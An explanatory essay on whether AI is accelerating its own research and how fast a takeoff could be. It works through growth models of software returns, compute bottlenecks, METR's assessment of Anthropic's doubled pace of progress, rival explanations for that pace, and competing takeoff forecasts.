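A is the level of AI software, such as its algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, and g is the growth rate of A. I is research input, and c is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, making the software four times as good halves the growth rate that the same research produces. The exponent λ describes how much extra research helps. If λ is 0.7, doubling the input makes the growth rate only 1.6 times as high, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work.

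When people do the research, input grows mainly through hiring and buying chips. If it grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of software settles at g = (λ/β) × n, where the two effects cancel. The ratio λ/β, called r, is the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of research input.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as good supplies twice as much research. Then I is proportional to A, and the equation becomes g = c × A^(λ − β). As the software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1 (λ is larger than β), slows down if r is below 1, and is exponential only if r is exactly 1.

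Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses β = 0.5, with λ = 0.35 in one case and 0.7 in the other, and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | Months it takes if r = 0.7 | Months it takes if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 13.3 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 14.8 | 9.1 |
| 4th | 16.4 | 7.9 |
| 5th | 18.2 | 6.9 |
| 6th | 20.2 | 6.0 |

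With r = 0.7, progress slows even though AI does all the research, so full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration. With r = 1.4, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after seven years and nine months, so some limit would have to stop the acceleration before then. The two cases are hard to tell apart at first, because the first three doublings take 40 months with r = 0.7 and 32 months with r = 1.4.

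### What is known about r

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r from the history of several kinds of software and got values above and below 1. For the chess program Stockfish, which has some of the best data, r was about 0.8. Eth and Davidson (2025) leaned towards a value above 1 for AI software, but with a lot of uncertainty.

The estimates vary so much partly because nobody knows how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. Suppose research input grew 4× a year. If efficiency grew 3× a year, r is ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.8. If it grew 10× a year, r is about 1.7. Both rates are within the range of published estimates, so the same history is consistent with either case in the table.

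Davidson (2026) returned to the question in November in *Updates from METR report* but gave no new value. Davidson thinks recent evidence makes acceleration more likely, but says it "could go either way".

### Experiments need chips

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better software doesn't directly produce more chips. How much this matters depends on how well research labor can replace computing power for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if neither input can replace the other and rises as substitution gets easier. Suppose the two inputs are equally important, and AI multiplies research labor by ten while the number of chips stays the same.

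| How well labor replaces computing power | Increase in research input |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 5.5× |
| Elasticity of 1 | 3.2× |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 1.8× |
| Not at all | None |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labor could only double research input. With an elasticity of 1, there is no such limit, but the effective λ is halved because AI increases only one of two equally important inputs, so an r of 1.4 becomes 0.7. This is easy to miss when estimating r from historical data, because labs were adding both staff and chips during that period.

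Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got different results from two specifications. The first uses a lab's total research compute and finds that labor and compute are good substitutes. The second assumes that useful experiments have to be near the size of the largest models, and finds that the two are complements, so more of one is little use without more of the other. If research compute and the size of leading models both grow tenfold, compute grows tenfold in the first specification but not at all in the second. The data aren't enough to determine which specification is right, so the size of the bottleneck remains uncertain.

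Recent progress at Anthropic is evidence against the strictest view. Davidson points out that if chips were a hard limit, extra labor would have made little difference, yet AI seems to have sped up research there without faster growth in compute. The limit could still appear later, because early gains don't show that more will follow. In the third row of the table, adding labor produces almost a doubling and then practically no further gain.

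### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR worked from internal data and about 15 staff interviews over about 11 weeks. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

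METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9×, with an interval of 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With other labs' models included | 1.4× |
| Overall judgment of most of METR's team | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised them |

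The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row is more worrying, because most of the alternatives in it fit the data about equally well, and the lowest of them give hardly any speed-up. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster. The overall judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and an answer someone can grade.

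METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace doubled, for example, the other factors alone would have raised it by only 20%. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

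Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence to keep it from helping competitors. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role. The measured rise in scores is therefore much better supported than the 80% figure.

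*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, if automation plausibly explains the increase. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report had a central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The interval of 1.5× to 2.8× is too wide to show exactly when the pace reached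 2×.

### From eight times the code to faster research

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says the number almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much an 8× increase in code output would increase research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with the other half, such as planning experiments and discussing results. In the simplest economic model, if code output grows by a factor M and coding took a share s of the time, total output grows by M^s. With M = 8 and s = 0.5, research output grows by about 2.8×.

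This result changes surprisingly little if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If they were very hard to substitute, researchers who could code faster would spend most of the time saved on other tasks. To produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to make coding much faster, about 23× in one of Kwa's cases, and the time freed for other work would bring the total speedup to 2.75×. If they were easy to substitute, researchers would move almost all their time to coding. AI would then need to make coding only 4.2× faster to produce the same amount of code, and the total speedup would be 3.1×.

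The larger problem is that a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2023. If AI helps more with simple code than difficult code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3× and 2.7×. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4×, which lowers the estimate for total output to around 2×.

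People also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between tasks in a project. Suppose a researcher used to write one program a week and now writes eight, but the seven new ones are each worth only a tenth as much as the first. The code is then worth 1.7 times as much as before, and if coding takes up half of the researcher's time, total output rises to only 1.3 times its earlier level. Kwa still thinks the speedup is probably above 2×, with 2.5× a reasonable central estimate, but others at METR disagree.

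The number of experiments measures research more directly than the number of lines of code. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, describes data that OpenAI published in November. Code per contributor had also risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had grown far less and had almost leveled off. Researchers may be running better or larger experiments, or they may have run out of chips.

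Even when researchers really do work faster, AI progress speeds up by less. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research that, if compute stays the same, the speed of research and development is proportional to researcher speed raised to the power 0.55. By that estimate, a 2.8× speedup of researchers speeds up research and development by 1.8×, and doubling the speed of research and development requires a 3.5× speedup of researchers.

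Cotra works backward, calculating how much faster researchers must be for capabilities to advance twice as fast. Progress comes from better software and from training on more chips. If compute grows 5× a year and software efficiency 10×, software provides 59% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the total growth rate without faster growth in compute then requires software to improve 2.7 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. If labor and compute are equally important for research, researcher speed must rise by the square of that, or 4× to 9×. Cotra raises this to about 10× because faster researchers use up the easy improvements sooner, making the next ones harder to find.

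If Kwa's 2.8× is right, the same steps imply that software improves 1.7 times as fast and capabilities advance only 1.4 times as fast. That is within METR's range but well below its central estimate. But Kwa's estimate is for the spring, and the models had improved by October.

Cotra notes that staff at Anthropic reported a speedup of about 12× in October, close to the 10× in the calculation. This is weak support because the number comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions even an earlier estimate of 4×. Taken literally, that estimate would mean AI helps as much as if every employee did four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings.

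### Other explanations for the faster scores

Anthropic's scores could have risen faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. The simplest is that the company trained larger models. Claude Mythos, whose Preview version appeared in April 2026, belongs to a family of models larger than those in the Opus line that preceded it. According to Brinsa, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

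Mythos could still have been a one-time jump. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line for the company's earlier models on its version of the ECI. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the line, so the gain had not yet spread beyond one family of models.

A jump also makes the slope after the bend depend heavily on where the line bends. When Anthropic put the bend at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.9×. With the bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3×. That slope was steep mainly because the line had only two months to reach Mythos Preview.

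Progress after Mythos was too fast for a one-time jump to explain the whole increase. Mowshowitz explains that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models that METR saw kept improving quickly afterward, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7× to 1.9×. A jump can still explain part of the increase, since dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that METR's data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

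A rough calculation gives a similar answer. METR's steeper line rises 29 points a year, about 14 more than the old one. If 5.8 of those points came from a one-time jump, the remaining rise was about 23 points, or 1.5 times the old rate. The jump would then account for about 40% of the extra progress that year, and the rest would be real acceleration.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation for that acceleration. The best ECI scores across the industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's scores did not speed up then. They sped up in late 2025, by about as much. Anthropic may simply have got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. In that case METR's baseline, which starts in March 2024, includes the boom for the industry but not for Anthropic.

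This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4× when METR includes other labs' models, and why the industry's best scores are not rising four times as fast as before 2024, as they would be if the whole frontier had doubled its pace twice. METR guesses that AI causes 80% of the current increase, which contradicts this explanation, but it could not publish its reasons. On the public evidence alone, late reinforcement learning explains the scores about as well as AI-assisted research does.

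A sudden improvement can also come from human work already under way, when several old problems are solved at about the same time. OpenAI's models began to predict text much better in about March 2026. *gw's Shortform* (2026) attributes most of this change to two years of delayed improvements to pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model of that time as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation covers only OpenAI's data, and applying it to Anthropic would require evidence of a similar backlog there.

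Anthropic may also have tuned its models to the tests. Its version of the ECI includes internal benchmarks, and its researchers work on the weaknesses those reveal. In the spring, Todd noted that Mythos looked ahead of the trend on Anthropic's version but about on trend on the public one. Tuning would produce that gap, but so could the different tests in the two versions. Tuning to internal tests is unlikely to explain everything, because nostalgebraist also finds Anthropic's change of slope in the public index.

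The public index has a narrower version of the same problem, because the speed-up that Epoch AI found was concentrated in mathematics and programming. Progress there helps AI research, much of which is programming. But the index may overstate how much better models have become at choosing what to study, and in the research equation, I can grow in proportion to A only if AI does that too.

### One doubling and a pace that keeps rising

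Even if METR is right and AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the feedback loop could have an r well below 1.

Before automation, software growth settles at r × n, where n is the growth rate of research input. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips also grows at rate n, research input grows at g + n, where g is the growth rate of software, because the software improves and there are more chips to run it on. Growth then settles where g = r × (g + n), so g = rn/(1 − r), which is 1/(1 − r) times the old pace. Progress ends up twice as fast if r = 0.5 and 3.3 times as fast if r = 0.7. The pace rises while AI takes over the work, which looks like the beginning of runaway growth, and then levels off. Davidson similarly expects that automating AI research would make progress 2 to 3 times as fast even if no further acceleration followed.

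If AI's help stops increasing, the speed-up fades. Suppose software normally improves 3× a year and β is 1. AI then suddenly makes researchers productive enough to improve software twice as fast, but gives them no further boost. Improvements now get harder to find more quickly than before, while research input grows no faster than it used to, so the pace falls back toward normal. It is 1.2 times the old pace after one year and 1.06 times after two.

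For AI progress to stay at twice its old pace, research input has to grow at twice its old rate. If input used to double every year, it now has to quadruple every year, so the boost from AI must double every year. Cotra makes this point about Anthropic, whose human workforce can't suddenly grow fast enough to supply the extra input. For the pace to keep rising, the boost would have to grow even faster.

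The boost may be growing that fast. Davidson divides the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labor, more labor produces more total research, and more research produces better models. Davidson concluded from Anthropic's evidence that the first step is much stronger than it had seemed, because a moderate rise in scores came with a large rise in useful labor. Davidson's view of the other two steps changed less. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

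METR has measured one change of slope and has about a year of scores since then, so it can barely tell 1.5× from 2.8×. To show that the pace keeps rising, it would have to find a second increase, such as from 2× to 3×, without faster growth in chips. A single larger model could look like such an increase for a few months, so the evidence would need to cover several models. The evidence would be stronger if labs published some of the records that Chan and colleagues recommend tracking, such as the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and how much compute goes to experiments. Outsiders could then compare growth in research input with growth in capabilities and estimate r for the period in which AI does much of the work.

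## How growth at different rates changes forecasts of takeoff speed

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level, or to much faster economic growth. People who disagree about its speed often accept the same trends but disagree about how they combine, or are estimating the length of different transitions.

### Takeoff in capability and takeoff in the economy

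According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. These definitions don't specify when a takeoff begins or ends. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, about six times the usual rate, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history.

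Steady exponential growth in AI's output can pass or fail this test, depending on the growth factor. The discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple case in which AI can do any human work, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300. Over the four years before that, AI output rose from about 1 to 100, so the total had already almost doubled. Other growth factors give different results:

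| Growth factor of AI output | Growth in total output over the four years before the first one-year doubling | Result of Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2.9× | Slow |
| 3× | 2.0× | Borderline |
| 4× | 1.5× | Fast |
| 10× | 1.1× | Fast |

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing at about 4× a year in September and October 2026, which is close to the dividing line. But revenue isn't output, and revenue would have to keep growing at that pace until it was several hundred times larger.

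Other definitions measure takeoff by AI capability instead. Davidson measures the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives Davidson's original odds, which assume that AI reaches the 100% level by 2100. The chance of a takeoff in under three years was about 50% for tasks across the whole economy, but only 30% for tasks in AI research. AI should reach 20% of research tasks earlier, while progress is still slower, so takeoff measured on those tasks takes longer.

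A takeoff in capability could finish before one in the economy begins. For example, a lab could have AI that outperforms all its researchers while most companies have yet to buy it and GDP is still growing at its usual rate.

### A forecast built from its parts

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If physical compute grows 5× a year and efficiency an illustrative 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOM). If growth in physical compute slows to 2× a year, effective compute grows 6× a year, or 0.8 OOM. That is a third slower in OOM terms, so an increase in effective compute that would have taken four years takes six. To restore the old pace, efficiency would have to grow 7.5× a year.

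That calculation leaves efficiency growth unchanged, although researchers need compute to find better methods, and some methods pay off only in large training runs.

| If growth in physical compute falls from 5× to 2× | Efficiency | Effective compute | Slowdown in OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth doesn't change | 3× | 6× | 34% |
| Part of it depends on scale | 2.2× | 4.4× | 46% |
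| It slows in the same proportion as compute | 1.6× | 3.2× | 57% |

The middle row uses the exponent of 0.35 implied by Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. The last row follows *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which assumes that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that scale matters less than results like Gundlach and colleagues' suggest. They compared modern methods with ones from many years earlier, when training runs were far smaller. Davidson guesses that companies compare new methods with those of a few months ago. If so, compute has grown little in between, and few of the measured gains depend on that growth. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle this.

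Doubling the pace of progress means squaring the annual growth factor rather than doubling it, so effective compute would have to grow 225× a year instead of 15×. If physical compute still grew 5× a year, efficiency would have to grow 45× instead of 3×. At triple the pace, efficiency would have to grow 675× a year.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, asked how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple, so that it would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among eight experts and 8% among ten superforecasters. If AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters would raise their estimate to 18%, while the experts would hardly change theirs. These numbers are rough because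 so few people took part, but they show that the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would learn to do such projects.

### Three cases for 2027 to 2030

AI companies spend money on compute, which helps them build more capable models, and those models bring in revenue that funds more spending. Growth could change first at any of these steps. The cases below start with effective compute growing 15× a year and assume that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude of effective compute.

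| | Spending slows first | AI research speeds up first | Adoption lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2× | 5× | 5× while the money lasts |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 45× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 6× | 225× | 15× |
| ECI points per year | 9 | 28 | 14 |
| Time needed for four years of progress at the old pace | 6 years | 2 years | 4 years |

If spending slows first, chip orders would fall within months. Data centers already under construction would still open, so training runs might not slow until 2028 or later. The labs could postpone the slowdown further by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

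Capability would keep rising in this case. Time horizons were about 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 110 days. If that growth slows by 34%, they would reach about nine years of human work by the end of 2030, and if it slows by 57%, about one year. Revenue could keep growing for a while as customers put existing models to use. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* finds that longer horizons are delayed more, because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

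If AI research speeds up first, capability measures rise above trend while chip sales stay on trend. If the pace doubled from the start of 2027, models at the end of 2028 would be as capable as the old trend predicted for the end of 2030. Revenue would rise less sharply, because labs would have no more chips than they would have had anyway and would want to use more of them for research. GDP might still be on trend in 2028. The table's constant 225× assumes that the speed-up neither fades nor causes further speed-ups, and whether that holds depends on r.

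If adoption lags, capability stays on trend at first, but customers are slow to pay for it. Suppose the two labs' annualized revenue, about $131 billion in October 2026, grows only 1.5× a year. It would reach about $700 billion by the end of 2030, less than AI investment would eventually cost each year even if it stayed flat at $1 trillion. Revenue from advertising and other cloud customers would help, but lenders would probably become unwilling to keep lending before then. Spending growth would then slow, perhaps in 2028 or 2029, and capability growth would slow after that.

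There were some signs of the second and third cases in late 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests faster research, and OpenAI's flat revenue might be an early sign of slower adoption. Spending was still accelerating.

### The case for a rapid takeoff driven by software

The best argument for a rapid takeoff is that software needs no new factories, so the feedback loop in AI research could keep accelerating on chips that a lab already owns. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) discusses whether the need for chips to run experiments, or the time it takes to train each new model, could slow this loop. If a training run takes three months, for example, a lab can train at most four generations of models a year, so making six years of progress in one year would require a year and a half of progress per generation.

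AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the loop in three stages. AI first automates coding. It then acquires research taste, which is skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Finally, it improves itself without human researchers. Progress accelerates in the last stage if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Otherwise, progress slows until more compute is available. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, estimated a 30% chance that going from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three.

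The forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's assessment implies a 1.7× speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown.

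Their methods mostly put the first milestone between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, and METR's readers can't check much of its evidence. Small changes in an assumed growth rate also shift the dates a lot.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes a simpler model from August 2026. It assumes that AI makes programmers 2× as fast, that the gain over 1× doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to a 20× speedup. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model forecasts full automation in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.6 months moves the date to November 2027, and one of ten months moves it to early 2030.

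The full model had the same weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one of the full model's 33 parameters could move its forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, which is hard to infer from past horizons. METR's alternative has eight parameters, but it also predates the November evidence.

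The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, initially predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the figure at 70–90%, but readers then had no reason to expect the 2027 dates that followed in November.

### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

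Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, had long argued that models were limited by their inability to learn well on the job. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

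Progress in mathematics was an important reason. In 2024, models could solve almost no problems in a high-school competition, and two years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel concedes that models are still poor at asking deep new questions, but thinks AI research needs this less than mathematics does. Labs mainly want methods that work, so a system that keeps testing combinations of known ideas would be very valuable to them.

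One critic replied that most of the work lies in defining what to measure. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The first is questionable because models that predict text about equally well can differ widely in capability. The second comes closer to measuring what current models lack.

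Patel also agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. The forecast relies instead on speed, with automated research fitting the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into one year. At 15× a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 11 million in six years. If physical compute contributes a factor of 5, better methods would have to contribute a factor of over 2 million. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's pace has doubled, so it would have to triple again to fit six years of progress into one.

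### The case for a gradual takeoff

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of a software-only explosion within three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil objects that a lab would have a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from data that models generate. For ten years of progress to fit into six months, the feedback loop of AI improving AI software would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before running out.

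Davidson notes that Anthropic's doubled pace is compatible with moderate bottlenecks that would cap progress at several times today's pace. A cap of three times the old pace would still fit 12 years of progress at the old pace into the four years from 2027 through 2030, so a compute limit alone isn't enough to justify a forecast of 2040.

The date also depends on how much progress full automation still requires. This table uses two invented distances and counts from the end of 2026:

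| Pace of effective compute | 5 OOM away | 12 OOM away |
|---|---|---|
| Double the old pace | Early 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 15× a year throughout | Early 2031 | Early 2037 |
| 15× until the end of 2030, then 4.5× as spending stops growing | Mid-2031 | Early 2042 |

If full automation is 5 orders of magnitude (OOM) away, a spending slowdown after 2030 barely changes when it arrives. If it is 12 OOM away, the slowdown delays it by five years. Someone whose median forecast is 2040 therefore has to doubt the software loop and also believe either that spending will slow soon or that the distance, which nobody has measured reliably, is long.

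Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), includes many of the constraints that would make takeoff gradual. Companies pay extra to expand quickly, chips approach physical limits, unautomated tasks limit output, and users can add a fixed resource such as land. But with its default settings, GATE doesn't predict a gradual takeoff in the ordinary sense. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlights its projection of 23% world economic growth in 2027.

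That number comes largely from enormous investment. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* explains that GATE's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, because AI could take over work for which people earn about $50 trillion a year. The five largest cloud companies actually spent nearly $500 billion, about 2% of that. GATE assumes a benevolent planner who knows how AI will develop, while real investors have to guess, so its default run better describes what the world could do than what it will do. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which should moderate investment. With GATE's median settings, artificial general intelligence arrives in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

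At the 23% annual growth that GATE projects, output would double in 3.3 years. If that growth lasted four years before output first doubled within a single year, the takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's test.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products as separate steps. Even if invention speeds up, people and institutions can change how they work only so fast. Safety also slows adoption, because a hospital or a power company can't try out an unreliable system on the public. On this view, AI transforms the economy over decades, as electricity did.

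The evidence on use fits this fairly well. About a quarter of US firms used AI in autumn 2026, and its effect on productivity was still hard to find. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. They struggle with this work, even though models can finish well-specified programming tasks that take a person a day.

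Slow diffusion is a much weaker argument against a takeoff in capability. An AI lab can adopt its own model on the day training finishes and doesn't need a regulator's approval to use it for research. According to Anthropic figures that Patel cites, Claude led under 1% of the company's research and development work in February 2026 and more than 26% in August. Slow adoption elsewhere would restrain the labs mainly by leaving them less money for chips.

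Each position therefore depends on a different growth rate:

| Position | Growth rate it depends on | What would count against it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid software-driven takeoff | Algorithmic efficiency, which must keep accelerating without faster growth in chips | AI does most AI research, but the pace of progress settles down |
| Gradual takeoff, Erdil | Physical compute and data, which limit what extra research can achieve | The pace keeps rising over several generations of models while chip growth stays the same |
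| GATE's default run | Investment, which must rise towards many trillions of dollars a year | Investment levels off although AI can automate much more work |
| Slow diffusion | The rate at which organizations change how they work | Ordinary firms hand whole jobs to AI within months of its being able to do them |

### Two inferences that fail

The first mistake is to infer explosive growth from one exponential series. In July 2026, Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic's revenue, then growing about 85× a year, would equal world GDP in early 2028 if the trend continued. He meant this to show how extreme the trend was, and warned that it covered only a few months. By October, revenue was growing about 4× a year from $81 billion, which moves the date to early 2032. A few months of data moved the date by four years, and neither date is a sensible forecast.

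Steady exponential growth in an AI input isn't enough to make economic growth explosive. Training compute has grown 4× to 5× a year since 2010, while the world economy has grown at its usual pace. For growth to become explosive, the growth rate of output itself has to rise. This could happen if AI increases output and the extra output pays for more AI, but only if every step in that loop keeps working.

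One saturating series doesn't rule out a takeoff. ChatGPT's user numbers may be approaching a ceiling, but that doesn't limit how many agents a lab can run. FrontierMath scores are close to 100%, so they have little room to rise even if models keep improving. A plateau counts strongly against a takeoff only if it affects an input to AI progress that nothing else can replace. Chips for experiments would be such an input if extra research labor can't substitute for them.

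### When one method levels off and another takes over

AI progress can continue after one method levels off if another replaces it in time, as with the engines behind the airspeed record. Suppose that three methods can each add 20 points to a capability index, and that each follows an S-curve whose steepest point comes two years after the previous method's.

| Year | First method | Second method | Third method | Total | Gain that year |
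|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 | |
| 2 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 10.0 | 0.9 | 30.0 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 39.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 56.1 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 59.0 | 2.9 |

The first method has almost leveled off by year 3, but the total keeps rising in nearly a straight line until year 5, and then slows only because there is no fourth method.

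Something like this happened at OpenAI. Reinforcement learning and reasoning kept capability rising while text prediction hardly improved, until progress in text prediction picked up again in 2026. Progress on a method can therefore flatten because developers have neglected it, as well as because it has no gains left, and it can resume once they return to the method.

In the table, total progress averages about 20 points every two years, or 10 a year. If new methods arrived every year instead, it would average 20 a year, even if no method were any better. Finding the next method sooner is one way AI could speed up its own development. For the pace to keep rising, the gaps between methods would have to keep shrinking, or each new method would have to add more than the last. We can't infer either from a smooth past trend, because a steady supply of equally good methods would also produce one.
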